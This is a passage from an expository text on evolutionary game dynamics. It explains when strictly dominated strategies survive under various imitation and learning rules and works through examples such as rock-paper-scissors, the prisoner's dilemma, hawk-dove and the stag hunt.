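The theorem guarantees survival only if the penalty is small enough, and it gives no threshold. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore computed the cycles numerically for the game with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The table shows the largest penalty at which the twin's share keeps returning to a given level.

| Level the twin keeps reaching | Brown-von Neumann-Nash | Smith |
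|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

A penalty of 0.66 is large when the gap between a win and a draw is only 1. The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own. An agent losing badly with paper or rock will switch to the twin even when the twin earns less than the population average, whereas under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic no agent adopts a below-average strategy.

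They also tried the logit dynamic, which falls outside the theorem because it violates positive correlation. With very little noise and a tiny penalty, the twin's share repeatedly comes close to 2/7. Scissors alone would peak at about 4/7 under the best response dynamic, and scissors and its twin split that share almost evenly. As the penalty grows, the twin's share falls quickly if the noise is low and more slowly if it is high. This is because agents using the logit rule choose the twin e^(−d/η) times as often as scissors, where d is the penalty and η is the noise level. At a penalty of 0.1, that factor is 0.37 when η is 0.1, but only about 0.00005 when η is 0.01.

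Survival under logit is less surprising than under the Smith dynamic because logit agents, by assumption, choose every strategy some of the time. The twin would therefore keep a share even if the population came to rest. Hofbauer and Sandholm say they include positive correlation among their conditions partly because it rules out this kind of survival.

### Why the population must keep moving

Under the four conditions, a strictly dominated strategy can survive only if the population never converges. Nash stationarity means that a path can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy there, because anyone playing it could gain by switching.

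If payoffs stayed constant, with scissors ahead of rock and paper, twin players would keep switching to scissors at the rate d, however slow, until none were left. In a cycle, rock takes the lead before that happens, and when scissors next does well, players leaving paper switch to both scissors and the twin. Whether the twin survives depends on how large its penalty is compared with the swings in payoffs that drive the cycle.

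The theorem therefore does not show that dominated strategies survive in games where these dynamics converge, such as potential games. In the prisoner's dilemma, any dynamic that meets the four conditions leads to universal defection. Cooperation can persist at a rest point when people judge strategies from a few trials, but choosing this way violates positive correlation.

Survival depends on cycling, but the rock-paper-scissors examples, which use ordinary random matching, suggest that it doesn't require the hypnodisk game's unrealistic payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm used the hypnodisk game because it makes all the dynamics cycle at once, and Viossat agrees in a 2015 survey that the game is a technical device. Hofbauer and Sandholm argue that, for any game in which one of these dynamics fails to converge, adding a slightly worse twin of a strategy should produce a dominated strategy that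 survives. This has not been proved in general, partly because an extra strategy adds a dimension to the state space and the analysis becomes very difficult beyond three dimensions.

A more serious doubt is whether agents would keep playing the twin. Scissors always earns more than the twin by the same amount, and anyone who noticed this would stop playing the twin, whatever their usual rule of thumb. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people don't play strategies they know to be dominated, but reply that people often can't tell. To recognise a dominated strategy, an agent has to know what both it and the strategy that dominates it would earn in all circumstances. Agents may not have this information in a large game with many participants, which is also where people are most likely to rely on rules of thumb.

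Viossat offers anecdotal evidence that people keep playing dominated strategies. French children play a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Rock is never better than the well and sometimes worse, yet children still often play it. Third-year university students in Viossat's game theory class typically didn't see the problem with rock until they wrote out the payoffs. However, rock is only weakly dominated, since the two options have the same payoffs against scissors and paper.

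The reply is most convincing when the penalty is small and there are many strategies. A commuter choosing among hundreds of routes could easily keep using one that is always a minute slower than another, because traffic changes travel times by much more than a minute from day to day. The reply is less convincing for the largest penalties in the table. With four strategies and a penalty of 0.66, an agent who compared scissors with the twin a few times and remembered the results would soon see the pattern. Agents under the Smith dynamic miss it because they keep no record of earlier comparisons.

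## Copying rules that favour rare or common strategies

Imitation eliminates a strictly dominated strategy when it produces monotone growth, which depends on how agents choose whom to copy. In the standard models, an agent considers copying the first person they meet. Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed that if agents observe several others before choosing whom to copy, dominated strategies can survive, sometimes in large numbers.

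### The two steps of imitation

An agent who imitates first picks a strategy to consider and then decides whether to adopt it. The switching rate is the product of the two steps:

ρᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼxⱼ × rᵢⱼ.

Here λᵢⱼxⱼ is the probability that someone playing i considers j, and rᵢⱼ is the rate of adopting j after considering it. If agents consider the first person they meet, every λᵢⱼ equals 1. Substituting this rate into the inflow-outflow equation gives the growth rate per head:

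Gᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ(λⱼᵢrⱼᵢ − λᵢⱼrᵢⱼ).

Suppose two strategies always earn the same payoff, and the adoption rates depend only on payoffs. If every λ is 1, the two strategies grow at the same rate per head, however many people play each. If λ depends on how common a strategy is, one grows faster, and this can remain true even when it earns slightly less.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard the usual choice of λ = 1 as a historical accident from the replicator equation's origins in biology. Someone starting from how people copy would have no particular reason to assume it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat changed only the first step, so their agents still know a strategy's average payoff rather than judging it from one observed result.

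### Four ways to choose a candidate

Two of the four rules favour rare strategies. In one, an agent meets several people, lists the strategies they play and picks one from the list at random to consider. If one person plays strategy 1, two play strategy 2 and two play strategy 3, the agent considers each strategy with probability one-third, although only a fifth of the group plays strategy 1. In the other, an agent looks for someone who plays a different strategy, because it already knows how its own performs, and gives up after a fixed number of attempts.

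The other two rules favour common strategies. Under one, an agent considers whatever strategy most of the people they meet are playing, choosing at random if there is a tie. Under the other, an agent looks for reassurance, keeping their strategy if anyone they meet also plays it and otherwise considering the strategy of a randomly chosen person they met.

The table compares the rules by showing how many of 1,000 agents, on average, consider switching in each direction. The agents come from a large population in which 90 per cent play one strategy and 10 per cent play another. Depending on the rule, each agent meets three people or makes up to three attempts to find someone different.

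| How agents choose | From common to rare | From rare to common | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person met | 90 | 90 | Neither |
| List of strategies met | 122 | 86 | Rare |
| Search for someone different | 244 | 100 | Rare |
| Majority | 25 | 97 | Common |
| Reassurance | 1 | 73 | Common |

If the two strategies earn the same, agents who consider switching are equally likely to switch in either direction, so the strategy that more agents consider adopting grows.

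Searching helps the rare strategy because it mainly gives players of the common strategy more chances to meet someone different. They mostly meet one another at first and keep looking, while players of the rare strategy nearly always find someone different on the first attempt. The list and majority rules differ from copying a random person only if agents sometimes meet at least three people. With two, picking a strategy from the list, or breaking a tie at random, is the same as picking one of the two people at random.

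### A dominated strategy at a rest point

Mertikopoulos and Viossat's simplest example has two strategies with constant payoffs, u₁ and a smaller u₂. Agents try up to twice to meet someone who plays the other strategy. If they succeed, they adopt that strategy at a rate equal to its payoff, without comparing that payoff with their own.

A player of strategy 1 meets a player of strategy 2 at the first attempt with probability x₂, and at the second with probability x₁x₂. The chance of considering strategy 2 is therefore x₂(1 + x₁). The flows between the strategies are

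from 1 to 2: x₁x₂(1 + x₁)u₂,

from 2 to 1: x₁x₂(1 + x₂)u₁.

They balance when u₂/u₁ = (1 + x₂)/(1 + x₁). Since x₁ = 1 − x₂, this gives

x₂ = (2u₂ − u₁)/(u₁ + u₂).

The worse strategy survives if it earns more than half as much as the better one. It makes up 20 per cent of the population if it earns two-thirds as much, and a third if it earns 0.8 times as much. Any population that starts with both strategies converges to these shares. With up to m attempts, the worse strategy survives if it earns more than 1/m as much as the better one. With three attempts, its share at a payoff ratio of two-thirds rises to 32 per cent.

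This rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, and agents never stop switching strategies. If the payoffs are 3 and 2, the population averages 2.8, although everyone could earn 3. Positive correlation also fails, because the worse strategy's share rises when only 10 per cent play it.

The payoff ratio in this result is a ratio of copying rates. The adoption rule, called imitation of success, usually sets this rate at K + Fⱼ, where K is a constant that keeps the rate positive. K cancels out under the replicator equation, but it matters under the search rule. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, where agents make up to two attempts, cooperation dies out if K is zero. If K is 2, the population settles with 25 per cent cooperating. Defectors then earn 1.5 and cooperators 0.5, but agents copy them at rates of 3.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3. How much less a surviving strategy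 can earn than its rivals therefore depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying.

Copying rules that favour common strategies can make the lower-payoff strategy take over. With payoffs of 3 and 2, K = 0 and agents who follow the majority of three people, that strategy spreads to everyone if more than about 69 per cent play it at the start, and dies out if fewer do.

### Rules that compare payoffs

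In these examples, agents sometimes give up a better strategy for a worse one because they never compare the two. Mertikopoulos and Viossat accept that this is debatable and also studied agents who switch only to a strategy that earns more than their own. With two strategies, the worse one then always dies out because nobody switches to it.

With more strategies, these rules satisfy positive correlation regardless of the bias in the first step, because every switch is to a strategy with a higher payoff. The population moves whenever the strategies in use earn different payoffs. A path that starts with every strategy in use can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only if the population keeps moving, as under the Smith dynamic.

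In their simplest example of this kind, an outside opponent keeps the population moving by alternating between two actions, L and R, for one unit of time each. Strategy 1 earns 1 against L and 0 against R, and strategy 2 earns the reverse. Strategy 3 always earns slightly less than strategy 2. Each agent tries up to four times to find someone using a different strategy, then switches to that strategy at a rate equal to the gain in payoff.

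When the opponent plays L, people want to leave strategies 2 and 3 for strategy 1. If strategy 3 is rare, its players often meet someone playing strategy 2 first and stop searching, although strategy 2 is not much better. Players of strategy 2 mostly pass over one another and keep looking, so a larger fraction of them switch to strategy 1. In simulations, strategy 3 averaged about 20 per cent of the population with a payoff penalty of 0.05, and about 10 per cent with a penalty of 0.1.

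To study a population that cycles by itself, Mertikopoulos and Viossat reused the dominated twin in Hofbauer and Sandholm's hypnodisk game. If the first step favours rare strategies, then for any chosen level below one-half, there are versions of the game in which the twin's share stays above that level from most starting states. If the first step favours common strategies, the twin's share can stay above any level below 100 per cent, provided the twin starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it. As before, the theorem requires a small penalty, but the twin also survives in simulations of ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

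The list rule also connects the replicator equation to the Smith dynamic. Suppose people switch at a rate equal to the payoff gain. If each person meets one other, the result is the replicator equation. As the number they meet grows, the list comes to include every strategy in use, and the result approaches the Smith dynamic. The twin can therefore survive under the Smith dynamic even if nobody invents unused strategies, as long as people consider rare strategies more often than they would by copying the first person they met. Preliminary simulations suggested that dominated strategies do less well when the list is short.

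### Comparing mainly with similar strategies

Some biases in the first step break monotone growth without letting dominated strategies survive. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024) studies agents who mostly compare themselves with people doing something similar. For example, bus passengers might compare bus routes more often than they think about driving.

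In a simple version, an agent meets someone from the whole population with probability w and someone from their own group of strategies otherwise. The agent then copies a higher earner at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs. The growth rate per head is

Gᵢ = Fᵢ − wF̄ − (1 − w)F̄_g,

where F̄_g is the average payoff in strategy i's group. Suppose driving always earns 3, an express bus 2 and a slow bus 0, with equal numbers on the two buses and w = 1/4. Bus passengers average 1, so the express bus's growth rate exceeds that of driving by

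(2 − 3) − ¾(1 − 3) = 0.5.

The express bus grows faster even though driving strictly dominates it, because dissatisfied passengers on the slow bus mostly look at the other bus.

This advantage is temporary. As people leave the slow bus, the average for bus passengers rises towards 2, and the difference in growth rates falls to −0.25. The express bus then dies out, at a quarter of the speed it would under the replicator equation. The proof uses a quantity that covers both the strategy and its group:

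ln(x_car/x_express) + 3 ln(x_car/x_bus),

where x_bus is the share on either bus. The group terms in the growth rates cancel, so this quantity rises at exactly the payoff difference between driving and the express bus, which is 1. It grows without limit, and that is possible only if the express bus's share goes to zero.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm used a similar adjustment to relative entropy to prove that every ESS is asymptotically stable under these dynamics. Monotone growth is therefore sufficient but not necessary for eliminating strategies that another pure strategy dominates. A bias towards rare strategies has a different effect because it gets stronger as a strategy declines, whereas the express bus's advantage disappears along with the slow bus.

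### Conformist copying and cooperation

Researchers on cultural evolution studied majority copying long before this work. Boyd and Richerson called it conformist transmission in the 1980s. By definition, conformist learners adopt a common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would imply. In an example from *Model 5*, an online tutorial on conformist bias, 70 per cent of a population have a trait. An unbiased learner adopts it with probability 0.7, while a learner who follows the majority of three people adopts it with probability 0.784.

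Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, asked whether conformity could maintain cooperation in groups where defectors earn more. If p is the share of cooperators, their model changes it in each round of learning by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)β(b_C − b_D) + α(2p − 1)].

The first term in the brackets represents copying successful people. In it, b_C and b_D are the payoffs to cooperators and defectors, and β scales the payoff difference to lie between −1 and 1. The second term represents conformity, with strength α. The conformist part, p(1 − p)(2p − 1), is the change if everyone followed the majority of three people.

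Without punishment, the scaled payoff difference is −1. When nearly everyone cooperates, the brackets contain about −(1 − α) + α, so cooperation lasts only if α is above one-half. Henrich and Boyd considered such a high α implausible, because people that conformist would never take up a useful new practice. But the threshold depends heavily on the scaling, because dividing by the largest possible payoff difference cancels out the cost of cooperating. A trivial cost therefore requires as much conformity as a large one. In Mertikopoulos and Viossat's model, by contrast, any bias towards common strategies can protect a common strategy if its payoff disadvantage is small enough.

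Punishing defectors has only a small disadvantage when almost everyone cooperates, because only occasional mistakes need punishing. The conformity α needed to keep punishment common is roughly the error rate times the payoff a punisher loses, divided by the payoff the target loses. If errors occur 1 per cent of the time and the target loses twice as much as the punisher, α needs to be only about 0.005. If people also punish those who fail to punish, the threshold in a group of 20 falls to about 0.001. Cooperating then gives a higher payoff than defecting, provided the total penalty for defecting exceeds the payoff lost by cooperating.

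This explains how cooperation can last once it is common, but not how it becomes common, since universal defection without punishment is also stable. Henrich and Boyd suggested that cooperative groups do better and that other groups copy them. They had argued in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998) that people would be conformist because conformity beats both unbiased copying and individual learning under a wide range of conditions. Conformity's effect on cooperation would then be a by-product of a generally useful habit.

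### Copying different traits from different people

People can also copy parts of what others do. In the recombinator dynamics of *Mentors and Recombinators*, a type is a combination of traits. A learner copies one person's whole type with probability 1 − q, and with probability q takes each trait from a separately chosen person. Learners choose people in proportion to their payoffs. For a type made up of traits s and t,

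dx_st/dt = (1 − q)x_stF_st/F̄ + q(x_sF_s/F̄)(x_tF_t/F̄) − x_st,

where x_s is the share of people with trait s and F_s is their average payoff. The first term counts learners who copy the whole type, the second counts those who assemble it from two people, and the last counts departures. When q is zero, this is the replicator equation with a variable speed.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with promises. Each player makes a clear or vague promise to cooperate, then cooperates or defects. A court would enforce a clear promise but not a vague one, and making a vague promise lowers the player's payoff by 5.

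| Type | Payoff against vague defectors | Payoff against anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Clear promise, cooperate | 6 | 15 |
| Clear promise, defect | 1 | 10 |
| Vague promise, cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Vague promise, defect | 7 | 16 |

Vague defectors always earn 1 more than clear cooperators, so they would take over under any monotone dynamic. But when almost everyone is a clear cooperator, learners who take only one trait from a vague defector almost always take the other from a clear cooperator, and the resulting mixed types earn 10. Vague defectors therefore increase only through learners who copy both traits from them. Their growth rate is (1 − q) × 16/15 − 1, which is negative if q is above 1/16. A population of clear cooperators is then asymptotically stable, even though vague defection strictly dominates clear cooperation. A population of vague defectors is also stable, because it is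 a strict equilibrium.

Monotone growth still holds for single traits. At q = 0.1, a small group of vague defectors among clear cooperators shrinks at a rate of 0.04 from the start. The defection trait grows at first, because all defectors earn 16. But soon some defectors have clear promises and earn only 10. The average payoff to defection then falls to about 14.4, below the cooperators' 15, and the trait declines. Whole types can also have different payoffs at a rest point, although competing traits must have the same average payoff there.

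The model was inspired by genetic inheritance, in which parents pass on genes rather than whole combinations of them. Heterozygote advantage is a simpler case, involving two variants of one gene. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. If people mate at random, the sickle-cell variant settles at one-ninth of all copies of the gene. Then 79 per cent of people are born with no copies of the variant, 20 per cent with one and 1 per cent with two.

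The two variants have the same average fitness, about 0.91. People with one copy of each are the fittest of the three types, but they cannot make up the whole population, because when two of them have children, on average only half of the children have one copy of each.

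## Learning from single realised payoffs

The conditions on growth all compare average payoffs, but agents see only single results, which depend partly on luck. Some copying rules still favour the strategy with the higher average and others don't, depending on how agents respond to the size of a payoff gap.

### A safe strategy and a risky one

Suppose a safe strategy always yields a payoff of 1, while a risky one yields 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. An agent reconsidering its strategy meets one random member of the population, and the two compare their latest payoffs.

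Let r be the share playing the risky strategy. Safe players meet risky players at the rate r(1 − r), and risky players meet safe players at the same rate. If agents copy whoever did better, a safe player switches after seeing a payoff of 3, which happens in 40 per cent of these meetings. A risky player switches after getting nothing, which happens in 60 per cent. The flows are

from safe to risky: 0.4r(1 − r),

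from risky to safe: 0.6r(1 − r).

The risky share therefore falls at the rate 0.2r(1 − r), and the strategy with the higher average payoff dies out.

Now let agents copy at a rate equal to the payoff gap. A safe player who sees a 3 switches at rate 2, and a risky player who got nothing switches at rate 1. The flows become

from safe to risky: 0.4 × 2 × r(1 − r) = 0.8r(1 − r),

from risky to safe: 0.6 × 1 × r(1 − r) = 0.6r(1 − r).

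The risky share now rises at the rate 0.2r(1 − r). That is exactly the replicator equation, since the average payoffs differ by 0.2.

Copying whoever did better is not a cautious rule, because it can spread a risky strategy that has a lower average payoff. Suppose the safe strategy always pays 2 and the risky one pays 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.8. The risky strategy still spreads, because it does better in 60 per cent of comparisons and the size of the difference doesn't affect which strategy is copied.

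### Why a linear response works

Take a meeting in which a player of strategy i got u and a player of strategy j got v. Under proportional copying, the rate of switching from i to j minus the rate from j to i is

[v − u]₊ − [u − v]₊ = v − u.

Over many meetings, the luck of individual matches averages out and the net rate is Fⱼ − Fᵢ, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.

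The noise in single payoffs averages out only in the net flow between strategies. If agents knew the average payoffs, the switching rates in the example would be 0.2 towards the risky strategy and zero away from it. With single payoffs, they are 0.8 and 0.6. The difference is still 0.2, so the population as a whole moves towards the better strategy, but many agents switch to the worse one.

The result requires a linear response, because no other response to single payoffs ranks every strategy by its average payoff. Suppose agents copy whoever they meet at a rate c(v) that increases with that person's payoff v. When agents see average payoffs, every increasing c gives monotone growth. When they see single payoffs, a strategy's growth depends on the average of c(v), not on c of the average. If c is the square root, the risky strategy scores 0.4 × √3 = 0.69 against 1 for the safe one, and it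 shrinks. If c is the square, it scores 0.4 × 3² = 3.6 and grows, and it could still grow if its average payoff were below 1. Earlier, the shape of the response mattered only for comparisons with mixtures, but here it can reverse the order of two pure strategies.

### Which imitation rules always improve payoffs

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, proved that linearity is necessary as well as sufficient. In his model, each member of a finite population chooses an action, receives a random payoff between known limits α and ω, and then sees the action and payoff of one other member. Any two members are equally likely to observe each other, nobody remembers earlier rounds, and each member must use the same rule in every situation.

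Schlag calls a rule improving if a person placed at random in the population never expects to lose by following it, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever the others are doing. Equivalently, if everyone uses the rule, the population's average payoff is never expected to fall. In terms of the population state, this condition is Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ ≥ 0, a slightly weakened form of positive correlation. It is demanding because the same rule must satisfy it for all payoff distributions.

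His theorem states that a rule is improving exactly when it meets two conditions. Agents switch only to the action they have just observed. And for every pair of actions i and j there is a constant σᵢⱼ ≥ 0 such that, when i has paid u and j has paid v,

(probability of switching from i to j) − (probability of switching from j to i) = σᵢⱼ(v − u).

For the first condition, suppose a rule sometimes makes agents switch to an action that neither person used. If the two observed actions have identical payoff distributions and every other action always yields the minimum payoff α, switching to an unobserved action can only lower an agent's expected payoff, so the rule is not improving.

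The safe and risky strategies show how the proof of the second condition works. Let the risky one pay 3 with probability q and otherwise nothing. Write g(3) for the net switching towards it after a payoff of 3, and g(0) for the net switching after a payoff of zero. The risky strategy is better when q is above 1/3 and worse when q is below 1/3. An improving rule therefore needs qg(3) + (1 − q)g(0) to be at least zero above 1/3 and at most zero below it, so it must equal zero at 1/3. That gives

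g(3) = −2g(0).

A payoff of 3 is twice as far from the safe payoff of 1 as a payoff of 0 is, so the response to it must be twice as large. The same argument for other payoffs shows that all the responses must lie on one straight line. Under "copy whoever did better", the responses are equal in size, with g(3) = 1 and g(0) = −1, so the population moves away from the strategy with the higher average payoff whenever q, the probability of a payoff of 3, lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

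Since the left-hand side of the condition is a difference between two probabilities, σᵢⱼ cannot exceed 1/(ω − α). If payoffs were unbounded, every improving rule would have σᵢⱼ = 0, as never switching does, and would leave average payoffs unchanged. An agent must therefore know roughly how good and how bad outcomes can get.

The expected improvement is proportional to σᵢⱼ, so the best rules, of which there are several, use the largest value allowed. One ignores the other person's payoff and switches with probability (ω − u)/(ω − α) after receiving u. With payoffs between 0 and 3, safe players who meet risky ones then switch two-thirds of the time, and risky players who meet safe ones switch 60 per cent of the time. Under proportional copying at the highest possible rate, these figures are 27 and 20 per cent. The net movement from safe to risky is about 7 percentage points under both rules.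 Schlag prefers proportional copying because it is the only one of the best rules that never copies someone who did worse, and it achieves the same improvement with the least switching.

The theorem's relevance to real agents depends on whether they want a rule that never does badly in any situation. An agent who knows more about the situation might reasonably choose another rule. For example, copying whoever did better is harmless if luck adds a random amount with the same distribution to every strategy's payoff, because the better strategy then gets the higher payoff more often. If agents could see average payoffs, it would be the best rule. The theorem also assumes that each agent observes only one other. When agents observe two others, no single rule is best in all situations, but Schlag's *Which one should I imitate?* finds a variant of proportional copying that still leads to an aggregate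 monotone dynamic, that is, the replicator equation at a variable speed.

### Learning alone

A person with nobody to copy can still learn from their own payoffs. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) studied someone who chooses each action with some probability and adjusts these probabilities after every payoff, knowing almost nothing else about the environment. A rule is absolutely expedient if the learner's expected payoff rises from one period to the next in every environment where the actions differ in average payoff. A rule is monotone, in a sense specific to individual learning, if the probability of choosing a best action is expected to rise.

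Many rules have these properties, but all of them are related to the replicator equation, again because of linearity.

Suppose first that all actions have the same average payoff. Then no action's probability can be expected to fall. If one were expected to fall, a slight increase in that action's payoff would make it the best action while its probability was still expected to fall, so the rule would have neither property. Since the probabilities add up to one, none can be expected to rise either.

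If a gamble with the same average replaces one action's certain payoff, the actions' average payoffs are still equal, so all the expected changes must still be zero. The learner's average response to the gamble therefore equals its response to the certain payoff, which can hold for every gamble only if the response is linear.

Cross proposed the simplest rule of this kind in 1973. After a payoff of u from action i, the learner moves pᵢ a fraction βu of the way towards one and reduces every other probability by that same fraction. (Payoffs can't be negative, and β has to be small enough to keep βu at or below one.) The expected change in pᵢ is

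βpᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄),

where F̄ is now the learner's own average payoff. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares.

The safe and risky strategies again provide an example, with β = 0.1 and both probabilities at one-half. A payoff of 3 from the risky strategy raises its probability to 0.65, and a payoff of zero leaves it at 0.5. A payoff of 1 from the safe strategy lowers the risky strategy's probability to 0.45. The expected change in the risky strategy's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, in favour of the better strategy.

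That result holds in expectation, but a single learner can be unlucky. Each time this learner chooses the safe strategy, the risky one becomes less likely. About 3 learners in 1,000 would choose the safe strategy first and never try the risky one, and more get stuck with the safe strategy after early disappointments. In a large population of imitators, these accidents largely cancel out. Schlag shows that if everyone uses the best rule, most people very probably end up with the best of the actions present at the start.

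Oddly, Cross's rule makes the learner more likely to repeat an action after any payoff above zero, however poor. Other linear rules avoid this. For two actions, Börgers and colleagues found that one absolutely expedient rule outperforms all the others. When payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the learner is equally likely to choose either action, the fastest linear rule sets the probability of repeating an action equal to its last payoff, so a payoff of 0.2 makes the learner four times as likely to switch as to repeat.

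With more actions, the conditions are harder to state. In *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules*, Oyarzun (2014) characterised all such rules by writing the expected gain as a quadratic function of the differences in average payoffs. Under Cross's rule, that function is β Σᵢ pᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)², which is positive unless every action in use has the same average payoff.

### What survives when agents copy whoever did better

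Copying whoever did better asks less of an agent than proportional copying, since it requires only knowing which of two payoffs is larger. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, worked out the dynamic it produces when agents see single payoffs from random matches. Adding up the flows gives a simple growth rate per head:

Gᵢ = (chance of doing better than a random person) − (chance of doing worse).

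If a game has only two possible payoffs, every gap has the same size, so the dynamic is the replicator equation at a constant speed. In other games the results can differ sharply.

Loginov's example is a coordination game in which strategy 1 earns 10 against itself and 0 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 always earns 3. If a share x plays strategy 1, it averages 10x, so it is the better strategy when x is above 0.3. But a player of strategy 1 beats a player of strategy 2 only by meeting another player of strategy 1, which happens with probability x. The dynamic is

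dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

At x = 0.4, strategy 1 earns 4 on average and strategy 2 earns 3, yet strategy 1's share falls at the rate 0.048. With only two strategies, this violates monotone growth, payoff positivity, weak payoff positivity and positive correlation. The population rests at x = 0.5, where the strategies average 5 and 3, but not at the mixed Nash equilibrium, x = 0.3. Raising the payoff of 10 to 1,000 would move the mixed equilibrium to x = 0.003 without changing the dynamic.

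The rule can also destabilise an ESS. In the hawk-dove game, a hawk that wins the prize does better than any dove, and an injured hawk does worse. A hawk wins with probability 1 − h/2, where h is the share of hawks. The hawk share changes at the rate

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[(1 − h/2) − h/2] = h(1 − h)².

This is positive whenever both strategies are present, so hawks take over completely, and everyone averages −1 instead of the 1/2 they would get at the even split. The outcome depends on agents seeing the payoffs of individual fights. If two hawks always got −1 each, the average payoff from a fight, a hawk would do better than a dove only after meeting a dove. The population would then return to the even split, as it does under the replicator equation.

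The failure is milder in rock-paper-scissors. When a win earns 2 and a loss −1, equal shares of the three strategies are an ESS, and the replicator equation converges to them. Copying whoever did better ignores how much a win or a loss is worth, and Loginov shows that under this rule the population circles equal shares forever.

Strict dominance still has its usual effect if the better strategy is pure. Suppose strategy i earns more than strategy j against every opponent. Players of both strategies meet the same random mix of opponents, so i-players do better than any third person at least as often as j-players do, and they beat j-players more often than they lose to them. Strategy i therefore has the higher growth rate at every state where both are in use, and Loginov proves that j dies out. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperators decline at the rate

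c(1 − c)[c² + (1 − c)²],

where c is their share. At c = 1/2 this is half the speed of the replicator equation, and cooperation still disappears. The example matters because agents here sometimes switch to the dominated strategy. A defector who got 1 will copy a cooperator who got 2. More people make the opposite mistake-free switch, so the net flow has the right sign.

The protection does not extend to strategies that are dominated only by a mixture. In another of Loginov's games, strategy 1 earns 4 against strategy 3 and 1 otherwise, strategy 3 earns 1 against itself and 4 otherwise, and strategy 2 earns a fixed amount, say 2. An even mixture of strategies 1 and 3 averages 2.5 against every strategy. A population that starts with equal shares settles at 20 per cent playing strategy 1, 30 per cent strategy 2 and 50 per cent strategy 3. Strategy 2 survives because it does better than each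 of the others half the time, even though it averages 2 and they each average 2.5.

Strict equilibria stay stable because a rare deviant usually meets someone playing the equilibrium strategy, earns less than those who play it against each other, and switches back. Loginov proves that the equilibrium strategy takes over whenever more than about 71 per cent of the population already play it. This holds even when the strategy is barely better than the alternatives, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of the payoff difference.

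### Choosing between two equilibria in a finite population

Realised payoffs can also change which equilibrium a population reaches in the long run. In a stag hunt, for example, two stag hunters get 4 each, and a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter gets 3 when paired with a stag hunter and 2 when paired with another hare hunter, because they compete for the same hares.

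"All stag" and "all hare" are both strict equilibria. All stag is payoff-dominant, since everyone gets 4 there and 2 at all hare. All hare is risk-dominant, since hare averages 2.5 against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, while stag averages 2.

In a finite population with occasional random changes of strategy (mutations), neither equilibrium lasts forever. If each person mutates with probability ε, an escape that needs k simultaneous mutations has a probability of order εᵏ. So as mutations become very rare, the population spends most of its time in the equilibrium that takes more mutations to leave.

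Kandori, Mailath and Rob answered the question in 1993 by assuming that the strategy with the higher average payoff against all possible opponents always grows. In a population of 30, hunting stag has the higher average payoff only when at least 21 people hunt stag. Moving the population from all hare to all stag therefore takes 21 mutations, while moving it back takes 10, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

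In Robson and Vega-Redondo's *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996), people pair up at random once per period, and the strategy with the higher average actual payoff in those matches grows. Suppose everyone starts with hare, then two people mutate to stag and happen to be paired with each other, which has a 1-in-29 chance. They get 4 each and everyone else gets 2. If everyone then adopts the more successful strategy, the whole population moves to stag after only two mutations.

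Luck helps hare hunters less than it helps stag hunters. At best, every hare hunter meets a stag hunter and gets 3, but most stag hunters meet one another and get 4. Hare hunters therefore do better only if there are at least seven of them.

| Payoffs that decide which strategy grows | Mutations to leave all hare | Mutations to leave all stag | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all opponents | 21 | 10 | Hare |
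| One round of actual matches | 2 | 7 | Stag |

In a larger population three of these four numbers grow in proportion, while the number of lucky stag hunters needed stays at two.

The result depends on several conditions, one of which, as Miękisz points out in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, is that the population is large enough. Among four people, a single hare hunter gets 3 while the three stag hunters average 2.67, so one mutation is enough to move the population away from everyone hunting stag, and hare prevails. The same would happen in any population of up to 40 if a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter got 3.9 instead of 3.

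The number of rounds of matching in each period, before people reconsider their strategies, also matters. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any finite number of rounds if mutations are rare enough. But with ten rounds per period, the two stag hunters have to meet each other in at least six, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) shows that, for almost all payoffs, the population behaves as Kandori, Mailath and Rob predicted when the number of rounds increases and the mutation rate stays fixed. Which model applies therefore depends on whether mutations are rarer than misleading runs of matches. With many rounds and ordinary mutation rates, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's prediction looks like the better guide.

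It also matters that everyone switches together. Miękisz shows that if people revise one at a time, then with a fixed mutation rate and a large enough population, nearly everyone hunts hare in the long run. A lucky pairing then converts only one person before everyone is paired again, so stag hunting needs a long series of coincidences to spread.

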